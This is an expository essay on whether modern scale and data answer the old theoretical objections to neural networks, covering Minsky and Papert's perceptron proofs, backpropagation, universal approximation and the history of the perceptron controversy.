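# Have scale and data overcome the theoretical limits once raised against connectionism?

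## What is connectionism, and what counts as a theoretical limit on it?

Connectionism is the programme of explaining or building intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are set by training. The units and connections loosely resemble nerve cells and synapses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the programme is an alternative to the classical theory that the mind is something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language. A symbolic (or classical) system manipulates explicit symbols by rules that depend on how the symbols are arranged. For example, it can use the word order in "John saw Mary" to identify who did the seeing.

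From the 1960s to the 1990s critics argued, sometimes with proofs, that neural networks could not represent certain patterns, that nobody could train them at useful sizes, that they would not generalise, and that they could not explain the structure of thought and language. Much larger networks, trained on far more data, now beat people at chess and Go, solve Olympiad mathematics and write poetry. People disagree about whether this answers the critics, partly because "limit" covers very different kinds of claims.

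### From one unit to a language model

A single unit can sort junk mail from ordinary mail. Its three inputs, each 1 or 0, indicate whether the message contains the word "free", whether it has an attachment, and whether the sender is in the address book. Each input has a weight, a number that measures the strength of its connection. Here the weights are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3. For a message from a known sender that contains "free" and has no attachment, the unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get 0.8 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.5. This exceeds the unit's threshold of 0.4, so it outputs 1, for junk. A perceptron, the learning device of the 1950s and 60s, works the same way, with inputs from fixed feature detectors.

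Now suppose the message was an invitation from a friend, so that the right output was 0. Gradient descent corrects the unit by slightly changing each weight and the threshold in the direction that reduces the error. This needs a graded output, because a sudden jump from 0 to 1 gives no slope to follow. A common choice is to pass the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold (here 0.1) through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives 0.525. Measured as half the square of the distance from the right answer, the error is 0.138. The slope of the error for each weight is 0.131 times that weight's input. One full step therefore takes 0.131 off the first and third weights, leaves the second alone because its input was 0, and raises the threshold by 0.131. The output for the same message is now 0.427, and the error falls to 0.091. Training repeats such steps over many examples. The weights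 and thresholds it adjusts are the network's parameters.

Some tasks need hidden units, which sit between input and output and also have their weights set by training. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave the example of deciding whether a row of six 1s and 0s is symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so adding up evidence from each input separately can't solve the task. The network it described had two hidden units. Nobody programmed in a solution, but after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image positions. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancelled to zero, leaving both hidden units off, and the output unit came on by default. The sizes of the weights were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which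 gives each pattern on one half of the row its own total, so only its mirror image can cancel it.

Backpropagation computes how the weights in every layer should change. A forward pass computes each layer's output in turn. A backward pass then carries the error at the output back through the connections, so a hidden unit's share of the error depends on the errors of the units it feeds and on the weights connecting it to them.

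Current language models are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the contents of the two positions match. A small ordinary network then processes the result at each position. The original transformer had six layers for the input text and six for the output, which it produced one symbol at a time, feeding each symbol back in before computing the next. Any two positions can exchange information within one layer, whereas older recurrent networks process text in order and need more steps for longer texts. However, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive steps before producing the next symbol, however hard the question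 is.

Chain of thought gets around some of this. The model writes out intermediate steps and can read them before it answers, so a problem that needs more steps gets more computation, as *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes. The technique is now standard. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early use it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, from 16% to 47%.

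### Three periods and a rival

Network research has had three main periods. In the first, Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory from the late 1950s, and work slowed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs in 1969 of what such devices cannot do. Symbolic programs then dominated artificial intelligence. The second period, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates from 1980 to 1995 and calls a Golden Age, brought backpropagation and networks with one or two hidden layers. One of them, NETtalk, learned to pronounce English text. Defenders of symbolic systems replied that such networks could match patterns but not master rules. The third period began around 2012, when graphics processors and other technical advances made it practical to train networks with five to several hundred layers. The two camps were not entirely separate, since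 some connectionists hold that the brain's network implements a symbolic processor, in which case both descriptions could be true of the same mind.

### Four kinds of limit

The 1986 paper on backpropagation mentions four different ways a network might fall short.

An expressive limit is a limit on what a network can compute with any setting of its weights. For example, a network without a hidden layer cannot detect symmetry in its input, no matter how much training or data it gets.

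A training limit is a limit on which weights training can find in feasible time. Gradient descent may settle in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that they had no guarantee against this. In their experience it rarely did much harm, and then only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few connections created paths around the local minimum.

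A generalisation limit concerns what a network can get right beyond the limited data it was trained on. The same paper describes a network that learned the relationships in two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network trained on 100 of them and got the other four right. That was a good result on a very small test. Fitting the 100 facts did not guarantee it, since other weights could fit the same facts and get the other four wrong.

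The last kind, an explanatory limit, concerns what we can learn about human minds from a network. "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" calls its own learning procedure "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

Learning theorists draw the same lines between the first three. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, split the error of a trained network, over and above the best that any predictor could achieve, into parts that add up to an upper bound:

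excess error ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the error that remains with the best weights the network's design allows. Statistical error comes from seeing a finite sample instead of the whole population. Optimisation error is the gap between the weights that training found and the best ones for that sample. These terms are separate, so shrinking one does not shrink the others, and in classical analyses a larger network lowers the approximation error while raising the statistical error. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise treats expressive capacity, optimisation and generalisation as separate questions. None of the three terms measures whether a network explains how people do a task, because a network could make no errors and still do the task in a way that no person does.

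### What the universal approximation theorem settles

By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers had succeeded at enough tasks to raise the question of whether this reflected some general power or a lucky choice of problems. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function to within any tolerance across any bounded range of inputs. The hidden units can use any squashing function, meaning one that never decreases and levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other. George Cybenko independently proved the result for continuous functions by a different method.

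The case of one input shows why something like this should hold. A hidden unit with a very steep curve acts as a step, off below some point and on above it. Enough steps make a staircase that follows any continuous curve. If the curve never changes faster than its input does, a hundred steps between 0 and 1 keep the error within 0.01. This method becomes impractical with more inputs, because a grid that divides each of ten inputs into a hundred parts has 10^20 cells.

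The theorem leaves open how many units a network needs, as Hornik and colleagues pointed out. Later work reviewed by Jiao and colleagues gives rates at which the error shrinks as the network grows, and these vary enormously with the function. For functions with *s* well-behaved derivatives and *d* inputs, Dmitry Yarotsky constructed deep networks whose error shrinks roughly as *N*^(−*s*/*d*), where *N* is the number of parameters. With one derivative and ten inputs, halving the error with this construction takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Andrew Barron had earlier found a class of functions, defined by a condition on their frequencies, for which the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of units. Halving it then takes four times as many units, whatever the number of inputs. So even where universal approximation removes a limit in principle, a network may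 still need many more units or parameters to reduce its error, and how many more depends on the task.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but does not provide a way to find them through training. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for some problems, good networks exist but no algorithm can compute them.

The result does not guarantee generalisation either. Hornik and colleagues also showed that a network with *n* hidden units can match any values at *n* given points. For the family trees, 104 hidden units would therefore be enough to store the 100 training facts correctly and give any answer to the remaining four. Such a network amounts to a lookup table, and few psychologists would accept it as an account of how people know their relatives.

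The universal approximation theorem settles the question of what networks can represent when their size is unrestricted. "Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators" concludes that if a network with a hidden layer fails, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not fully determine.

### Predictions, theorems and verdicts

A network's success at a task can refute a prediction that networks would fail at it. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons for thinking that such models cannot explain" the structured thinking and one-shot learning (learning from a single example) of humans and other animals. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes the remark and judges it no longer plausible, given what networks can now do. This seems right insofar as Carruthers meant that networks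 are not capable enough, but their performance is much weaker evidence that they can explain how humans and other animals think and learn. Rothschild leaves open whether today's systems are good models of human learning, since they train on vastly more data than any person encounters and use algorithms with no known biological counterpart.

A working network cannot refute a theorem about what networks are unable to do. Such a theorem has the form "any device that meets these conditions lacks this ability", so a network that has the ability must fail at least one of the conditions. The symmetry detector of 1986 did not refute the proof about networks without hidden layers, because it had a hidden layer. A network's failure to learn a task does not establish a theoretical limit either, since the network may be too small or badly trained. Only a proof can rule out every setting of its weights.

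An old objection can therefore meet one of five fates:

- The theorem's assumptions no longer apply. The proof is sound, but engineers now build networks that it does not cover.
- The cost has become affordable. The task was possible all along, and it took more units, data or computation than anyone then had.
- The hard cases are not the usual ones. A worst-case result establishes that some instances of a problem are hard, which leaves open how hard the ones met in practice are.
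- The limit still binds. Larger networks of the same design run into it as well, though there may be a way round, such as letting a model write out intermediate steps.
- The matter is disputed. The evidence is inconclusive, or the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence.

More than one of these can apply to a single objection. Critics objected that backpropagation needs an enormous number of repetitions, while a child who sees one Segway and hears its name knows what a Segway is. Engineers with enough processors can now run that many repetitions, but the objection is still disputed among psychologists who want to know how the child does it.

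## What did Minsky and Papert prove about perceptrons?

The best-known theorems about what networks cannot do concern one precisely defined device. Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons* (1969), set out to study the simplest parallel machines that could still do interesting computations. The input to their perceptron is a grid of points, called the retina, and each point is black or white. The black points make up a figure, X. The perceptron answers a yes-or-no question about X, such as whether it is a circle, in two stages. First, a fixed set of feature detectors φ₁, φ₂, … φₙ (the book's term is "partial predicates") each give a 1 or a 0, depending on some of the points. Then, like the junk-mail unit, the device compares a weighted sum with a threshold θ:

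answer yes if and only if α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

Training can change the weights α and the threshold, but not the detectors. One of the book's examples is a seesaw with seven equally spaced places for pebbles. Detector *i* has weight *i* − 4 and is on when there is a pebble at place *i*. The threshold is 0, so the perceptron outputs yes exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

The definition by itself excludes almost nothing, because a single detector could compute the whole answer. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted the detectors. In a diameter-limited perceptron, all the points a detector depends on lie within a fixed distance of each other. In an order-limited perceptron, a detector may depend on points anywhere on the retina, but on at most *k* of them. The order of a task is the smallest *k* for which some perceptron can do it. A task of order 50 is therefore impossible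 for any perceptron whose detectors each depend on 49 points or fewer, however many detectors it has and however they are weighted.

### XOR

XOR is the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single threshold unit could do it, with weights α and β on the two inputs. The four possible inputs would then require:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: α > θ
- only the second on: β > θ
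- both on: α + β ≤ θ

Adding the second and third lines gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so α + β > θ, which contradicts the fourth line. The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) show the same result geometrically, with the four inputs as the corners of a square. No straight line separates the two "yes" corners from the two "no" corners.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. Both add up the inputs with weights of 1, but the first has a threshold of 0 and the second a threshold of 1. The output unit gives the first a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.

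| Inputs | First hidden unit (sum > 0) | Second hidden unit (sum > 1) | Weighted sum at output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

This network is the two-input case of a design that Minsky and Papert (1967) published in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, two years before the book came out.

A perceptron in the book's sense can compute XOR too, if it has a detector that is on only when both inputs are on. Giving that detector a weight of −2 and each single input a weight of 1 produces the right answers with a threshold of 0. XOR therefore has order 2, so at least one detector has to depend on both inputs, which are the entire input. The parity theorem shows that the same is true of parity, which extends XOR to any number of inputs: at least one detector has to depend on all of them.

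### Why parity on *n* points has order *n*

Parity is the task of telling whether the number of black points on a retina is odd, and XOR is the case of two points. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron that computes parity on a retina of *n* points must have at least one detector that depends on all *n*.

The proof starts by reducing the detectors to simpler ones called masks. A mask is on when every point in some chosen set is black. Any detector that depends on *k* points equals a weighted sum of masks with at most *k* points each. For example, "the first point is black and the second is white" is the mask for the first point minus the mask for the pair. So it is enough to prove the theorem for masks.

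The next step is a symmetry argument, which Minsky and Papert called the group invariance theorem. Shuffling the points of the retina does not change how many are black, so it does not change the right answer. If some perceptron computes parity, then so does every copy of it with the points shuffled. Averaging the weights of all these copies gives a new perceptron. Every copy gives an odd figure a total above the threshold, so the average total is also above it. No copy gives an even figure a total above the threshold, so the average total is not above it either. The averaged perceptron therefore also computes parity, and it gives the same weight to all masks of the same size, because some shuffle turns any one of them into any other.

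The problem now depends on a single number, the count *m* of black points. The number of masks of size *j* that are on is the number of ways to choose *j* points out of *m*, which is a polynomial of degree *j* in *m*. If no mask has more than *k* points, the total evidence is a polynomial of degree at most *k*. To get parity right, the total must be no higher than the threshold when *m* is 0, above it when *m* is 1, no higher when *m* is 2, and so on up to *n*. A polynomial needs a degree of at least *n* to cross a level *n* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. For XOR, where *n* is 2, one-point masks would give a straight line, which can't rise above the threshold and then fall back.

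Complexity theorists have used the method beyond perceptrons. They now call order "threshold degree", which is the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the right answer for every input. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) credits Minsky and Papert with first observing the link between symmetric functions and polynomials in one variable.

A task can depend on every point and still have a low order. An example from the 1967 paper is deciding whether a figure has exactly *M* black points. Each black point contributes a weight of 2*M* − 1, and each pair of black points contributes a weight of −2. With *m* black points the total is 2*Mm* − *m*², which reaches *M*² only when *m* equals *M*. The total has to rise and fall only once as *m* increases, so pairs of points are enough on a retina of any size.

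### Connectedness and convexity

Minsky and Papert used four figures to prove that no diameter-limited perceptron can detect whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. The four figures can each be drawn as three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical stroke at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The bars are so long that no detector depends on points near both ends.

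| Left end: middle bar joins | Right end: middle bar joins | Pieces | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | top | 2 | E |
| bottom | top | 1 | E + a |
| top | bottom | 1 | E + b |
| bottom | bottom | 2 | E + a + b |

Moving the left stroke affects only the detectors near the left end and changes the total by a. Moving the right stroke changes it by b. Since no detector covers both ends, moving both strokes changes the total by a + b. A correct perceptron must reject the first figure and accept the next two, so a and b must both be positive. But then the last figure has a higher total than either connected one, so the perceptron wrongly accepts it, however it was trained. The figure is connected exactly when the two ends differ, so this is XOR again, with the two inputs too far apart for any one detector.

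This proof does not apply to an order-limited perceptron, because a detector may depend on one point at each end. "Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns" contains a proof that covers this case. It uses figures in which every other row of a grid is black and some black points are scattered in the *m* rows in between. Such a figure is connected exactly when each of those *m* rows has at least one black point. Shuffling the points within a row does not change the answer, so the evidence can be averaged over these shuffles as before, which makes it a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the numbers of black points in the rows, x₁ to xₘ. The proof then takes xᵢ = (*t* − (2*i* − 1))² and lets *t* run from 0 to 2*m*. Exactly one row is empty when *t* is odd, so the figure is disconnected, and no row is empty when *t* is even, so it is connected. As a polynomial in *t*, the evidence has a degree of at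 most 2*k* but must cross the threshold 2*m* times, so *k* is at least *m*.

Each row in this proof needs 4*m*² points, so the proof shows only that the order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points. Minsky and Papert had improved this to the square root by the time the paper was printed. On a torus, a grid whose opposite edges meet, they found that the order grows in proportion to the number of points, and one of their constructions gives an order of one-twelfth that number. For a 100 by 100 grid, that would be about 830 points. According to the book, each detector on a torus of that size needs "many hundreds of points", and it makes little sense to call such detectors local.

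Holes cause much of the difficulty in testing whether a figure is connected. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, describe a method that adds up how much the boundary turns in each small neighbourhood. For figures without holes, each piece contributes 360 degrees, so the sum gives the number of pieces. The boundary of a hole turns the other way, so it cancels the contribution of one piece. Ruling out holes first would not help, because that amounts to checking that the background is connected, which is the same kind of problem.

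Convexity is far easier for a perceptron than connectedness, though the two sound like similar properties. A figure fails to be convex exactly when there are three points in a line with the outer two black and the middle one white. The perceptron needs only one detector for each such triple, with a weight of −1, and a threshold of −1. It then outputs yes unless at least one detector is on. The order is at most 3, however large the retina. Papert (1988) gives a similar contrast in *One AI or Many?*, noting that a small one-layer perceptron easily tells triangles from squares, while recognizing connectedness takes a very large one.

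Low order does not make a task practical, as Minsky and Papert warned in their 1967 paper. Their geometric examples need a number of detectors that grows roughly as the *k*-th power of the number of points, and a slight change in the definition of the pattern can make it unrecognisable. Combining two easy tasks can also produce a very hard one. If the retina is divided into regions A, B and C, deciding whether A has more black points than C is a task of order 1, and so is deciding whether B has more than C. But the order of the task of deciding whether both are true increases without limit as the regions grow.

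### What it costs to do a possible task

Some less famous results concern tasks that a perceptron can do in principle. Parity is again the simplest example. With masks as detectors, one solution gives single points a weight of 1, pairs −2, triples 4, sets of four −8, and so on. The total is 1 for odd figures and 0 for even ones. With three black points, for instance, it is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. On a retina of 20 points, this takes more than a million masks, and the largest weight is 524,288 times the size of the smallest.

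Choosing different weights would not help much. Minsky and Papert proved that for the total to exceed 2 for odd figures and stay below 0 for even ones, the average weight on masks of *j* points must be larger than 2^*j* in size. They also proved that a perceptron built from masks needs every possible mask to compute parity. Allowing *n* bits for each of the 2^*n* weights takes *n* × 2^*n* bits of memory, twice as much as a plain list of all the even figures. In *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter they released separately from the book, Minsky and Papert (1968) acknowledge that a perceptron can sometimes summarise its data compactly, but it cannot do so for parity. Classifying a new figure by its most similar stored example does worse than chance on this task, because changing any one point reverses the answer.

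The book states that for certain other tasks, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the number of points. Beyond about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the whole range. This mattered because part of the perceptron's appeal was that cheap analogue hardware might do the adding.

However, the size of the weights depends on the choice of detectors. *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013) describes a modern version of the problem, in which allowing a higher degree may reduce the total weight needed. Its polynomials are built from parities of sets of points instead of masks, so the parity of the whole input is a single term with a weight of 1. The rapid growth of the weights therefore comes from using masks, although parity has order *n* with any choice of detectors.

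Large weights also take a long time to learn. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that training will eventually find suitable weights if they exist. Minsky and Papert thought that this meant little by itself, because a real perceptron has a finite number of settings and trying them all would eventually work too. They thought the theorem needed to be supplemented by an estimate of how much faster training is. For parity, the mask that covers the whole retina is on only when every point is black. They calculated that, on a retina of *n* points, learning its weight takes at least 2^*n* presentations of the all-black figure, which is over a million for 20 points. Interactions with the other weights make learning take even longer. According to the book, the learning time for some geometric tasks grows faster than exponentially.

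A step-by-step program can do the same tasks with little memory. To compute parity, it checks the points one at a time and switches between "even" and "odd" at each black one. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert described a program that scans the grid and traces each new boundary it reaches. If the trace returns to its start without meeting a point earlier in the scan, the figure has a second piece. This method works for figures with reasonably regular boundaries. The program tracks only two positions, which takes little more than 40 bits of working memory on a grid of about a million points. Connectedness is hard for a perceptron because its detectors work independently and it combines their results only once.

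### Prior structure and the warning about scale

Minsky and Papert concluded that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They did not oppose learning machines, and noted that adjusting weights worked well in Arthur Samuel's checkers program because its detectors suited the game. But they saw little hope in giving a high-order problem to a general-purpose perceptron whose detectors nobody had chosen for the task. They answered the objection that people seem to be universal learners by saying that the brain and human culture provide a great deal of structure, and that children take years to become good at learning.

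The book does not prove this conclusion, since it never defines "prior structure" in general and its proofs concern particular tasks on a particular kind of machine. The proofs do make the conclusion convincing for perceptrons, because if the detectors cover too few points, no amount of data makes up for it.

Minsky and Papert also based their warning about scale on experience. They reported that perceptron projects usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that making the machines larger or running them longer rarely helped much. They expected no good from experiments that ignored "limiting factors that will assert themselves" when a small model is scaled up to a useful size. Parity, for example, is trivial with 2 points but hopeless for a mask perceptron with 200. Convexity is a milder case, because the order stays the same and only the number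 of detectors grows. How badly a small success scales therefore depends on the task. Papert still held this view in 1988, when he discussed a network with a hidden layer that had needed 2,232 training cycles to learn XOR. He wanted a theory of tasks that would explain that number.

### Which theorems depend on having one trained layer

The XOR proof applies to a single threshold unit connected directly to the inputs. The theorems about order apply more widely, to any device that decides by a single weighted vote among detectors that each depend on a limited number of points. Training the detectors as well would not help, because the proofs cover every possible detector within that limit. A network with one hidden layer can therefore compute parity only if at least one hidden unit depends on the whole input. With more layers, each unit can have only a few inputs and still depend indirectly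 on many points.

The parity network in the 1967 paper meets this condition. It has *n* working hidden units, each summing all *n* points, with thresholds from 0 to *n* − 1. The output unit weights them alternately +1 and −1. For 20 points, 20 hidden units replace more than a million masks, and every weight is 1 or −1. The combined task with regions A, B and C needs two hidden units, one for each comparison, and an output unit that turns on only when both are on.

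So the results on exploding weights and learning times for parity do not apply to networks with a trained hidden layer. The convergence theorem doesn't either, so it doesn't guarantee that training would find the weights of the 1967 network.

Minsky and Papert wrote in 1967 that the notion of order did not seem to apply to two-layer machines, and they had found no way to extend their averaging argument to the inner weights. They conjectured that to detect connectedness, such a machine would need an enormous number of hidden units, approaching the number of closed curves one can draw on the retina. They were "quite certain" that the deeper geometric properties would remain out of reach, but they had no proof.

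## Why were proofs about one-layer networks read as a verdict on all of them?

According to the familiar story, the 1969 book stopped research on neural networks for a decade or more. Lehigh University's library exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* gives a short version, which names XOR as a main flaw of the perceptron and says the critique made networks temporarily unpopular. *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, puts more of the blame on readers. It says the theorems were correct, but AI researchers read too much into them and almost completely abandoned networks.

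The dates don't fit either version well. In 1989, when networks were back in fashion, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he followed three American groups and found that two had given up on networks by about 1966.

### The groups that left before the book

Researchers knew the limits of a single trained layer long before 1969. In a 1961 review of the field, J. K. Hawkins used XOR as an example and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody knew how to train the layers in between. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections efficiently. Rosenblatt was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background, which Olazaran equates with the connectedness problem, and about recognising spatial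 relations and abstract concepts.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had built Madaline, a network with one layer of adjustable units and a fixed final stage, and then tried to make the second layer adjustable too. Its procedure looked for the smallest set of changes to the first layer that would correct the output, and changed the second layer only if no such changes existed. This worked in small experiments, including one with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but Widrow found no general rule. The units switched abruptly between two outputs, so there was no slope for gradient descent to use.

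Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He dropped networks and turned to other uses of the group's rule for adjusting a single unit, where the work was succeeding. The rule could train an antenna to become less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

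The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had the same difficulty with its Minos machine. Nils Nilsson, one of its members, wrote in a 1965 book that there was no known efficient way to train both layers at once. Money for the project was running out, and some members were impressed by Larry Roberts's symbolic vision program, which turned photographs into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of blocks. SRI hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach the group LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. SRI then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its route around a room of large blocks, with money from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Charles Rosen, who was important in getting the money, recalled that it took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

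These memories are from more than twenty years later. By 1989 it was widely known that the field had lacked a way to train hidden layers, which could have made the problem seem bigger in hindsight. But Hawkins's review and Nilsson's book, both published well before *Perceptrons*, describe it in similar terms.

Some participants blamed Minsky. Rosen said Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", but he also said that by the end of the Minos project each small advance was harder to make and hardly seemed worth the effort. The two statements are compatible, because Minsky had been arguing publicly against perceptrons since the late 1950s, and his quarrels with Rosenblatt at conferences were well known. Olazaran concludes that Minsky's arguments had already weakened the field by the mid-1960s and that the book was the final push. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, increasingly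 isolated, until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Publicity had made the dispute more bitter. At a 1958 press event, Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron judged figures by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told triangles from squares that appeared at random on either side. Critics held such claims against Rosenblatt, but symbolic AI had similar publicity. A 1970 *Life* article about Shakey quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Rosen thought the article contained a lot of rubbish but had brought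 the project useful attention. Exaggeration alone does not explain why connectionism lost its support while symbolic AI prospered.

### How one reading became official

The theorems in the 1969 book were about perceptrons with one trained layer. On deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called explaining or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem for networks with many layers. A reader could fairly find the passage discouraging, but could not fairly treat it as a proof.

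In 1970 David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, published a reply objecting that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as a final design, when its supporters saw it as a first step toward networks with several layers and feedback. He also pointed out that people are bad at judging parity and connectedness. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and people can hardly tell by eye which of the two patterns on the cover of Minsky and Papert's book is connected. Block thought these failures hardly counted against Rosenblatt, who was trying to approximate human perception.

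Block's point about layers was sound, although he could not say how to train them. His comparison with people was weaker. It supports the perceptron as a model of what people see at a glance, but a person can also find the parity by counting the dots one by one, which a perceptron can't do. Widrow considered the book's mathematics good but irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had been studying.

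Competent researchers thus drew different conclusions from theorems that none of them disputed. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) calls this "interpretative flexibility", a term from the sociologist Harry Collins. In Olazaran's account, a scientific controversy closes when one side has so many allies and resources that the other can no longer mount an effective challenge. The winning interpretation then comes to look like a fact, and later researchers build on it without reopening the question. By the late 1960s, symbolic AI's advantages included ARPA money, a programming language, and digital computers that could test for connectedness with a short program. According to the official interpretation, Minsky and Papert had shown why networks had to be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this interpretation became official because symbolic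 AI had become an institution, with its own authority structure and way of allocating resources. When networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the history, although the theorems had not changed.

This account explains convincingly how a result about one layer came to stand for all networks, but less convincingly why researchers left. Following Collins and the sociologist Bruno Latour, Olazaran holds that a theory's technical superiority results from the closing of a controversy and so cannot cause it. But Widrow left because his group failed to train a second layer and had more promising work to do. He did not move to symbolic AI or lose an argument with Minsky. If his group had succeeded, the verdict of 1969 would have been much harder to defend.

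Papert thought people had misread the book. He retold the connectionists' version of the history as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI, jealous of its sister, sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her so that it can keep the Defense Department's money. He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that part of the motive was to stop funding and effort from going into misleading practical applications. But he said that more than half the book reported favourable findings about what perceptrons can do. He blamed the misreading on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence, which led them to take a study of which tasks suit perceptrons as a judgement that networks were universally bad.

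Papert describes the theorems fairly, since they do distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. But the book's tone encouraged the broader reading. In their introduction, Minsky and Papert dismissed most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and described their motive as a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a holistic misconception. After interviewing Minsky, the writer Jeremy Bernstein reported that the two had set out to kill the perceptron, or at least to establish its limitations.

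### The 1988 reply to backpropagation

By 1988, backpropagation had closed the gap that Hawkins described by making it possible to train hidden layers, and connectionists presented it as the answer to *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert disagreed. In an epilogue to a new edition of the book, they argued that backpropagation is an efficient way of calculating a slope, so it has the same weaknesses as any method that improves a solution by small steps.

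Papert made the case to a wider audience using an example from the connectionists' own two-volume manifesto of 1986, the network that had needed 2,232 presentations to learn XOR. He called it Exor. The result could impress both believers and sceptics, because the network did learn XOR but learned it very slowly. Papert traced the difficulty to learning two tasks in the same weights. Either task alone, answering yes only to one-zero or only to zero-one, is much easier to learn than XOR. The extra effort was mild in Exor, but for perceptrons it can grow without limit, as with the regions A, B and C. He thought connectionists should assume that their new networks might have the same problem until somebody showed otherwise.

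Papert also rejected the idea that better computers had brought networks back. He wrote that the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease", so he looked for the cause in a cultural turn towards biology and holistic thinking. His premise also supports the simpler explanation that researchers in 1970 lacked a widely known method for training hidden layers.

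Between them, the epilogue and the essay make four claims that later experience could test:

- Gradient descent will fail on large networks, except for low-order problems. Small steps are enough for easy tasks but usually become impractical as tasks grow.
- Sampling noise will hide the signal. A network can see all four inputs of XOR on every pass, but a task with 30 binary inputs has more than a billion. Training must then estimate the slope from a sample, and chance differences between samples may swamp it.
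- Uniform networks must give way to many specialised ones. Papert thought that connectionists and symbolic programmers were making the same mistake in looking for a universal mechanism.
- Success on toy problems will not carry over. Papert wrote that networks "scale very badly", and that connectionists had no theory to show that performance would hold up at realistic sizes.

The symmetry detector of 1986 shows why these worries were reasonable. Symmetry has order 2, because a perceptron can check each mirror-image pair of positions separately, so success on it was no evidence about high-order tasks. The detector's weights doubled from one pair to the next, and if that continued, a row of 60 positions would need a largest weight about 537 million times the smallest. But a network with two hidden units for each pair can detect symmetry using only weights of 1 and −1, which takes 60 hidden units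 for a row of 60. Whether a solution scales badly can therefore depend on whether the network grows with the task. The first prediction concerns whether training would find those weights.

### Two later judgments

Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* treats these predictions as a single "anti-scaling hypothesis" and concludes that it failed. Liu argues that connectionism died in the 1960s because technical limits kept networks from scaling, and revived in the 1980s because backpropagation removed those limits. This explanation fits the interviews with Widrow and the SRI group better than the story about the book does.

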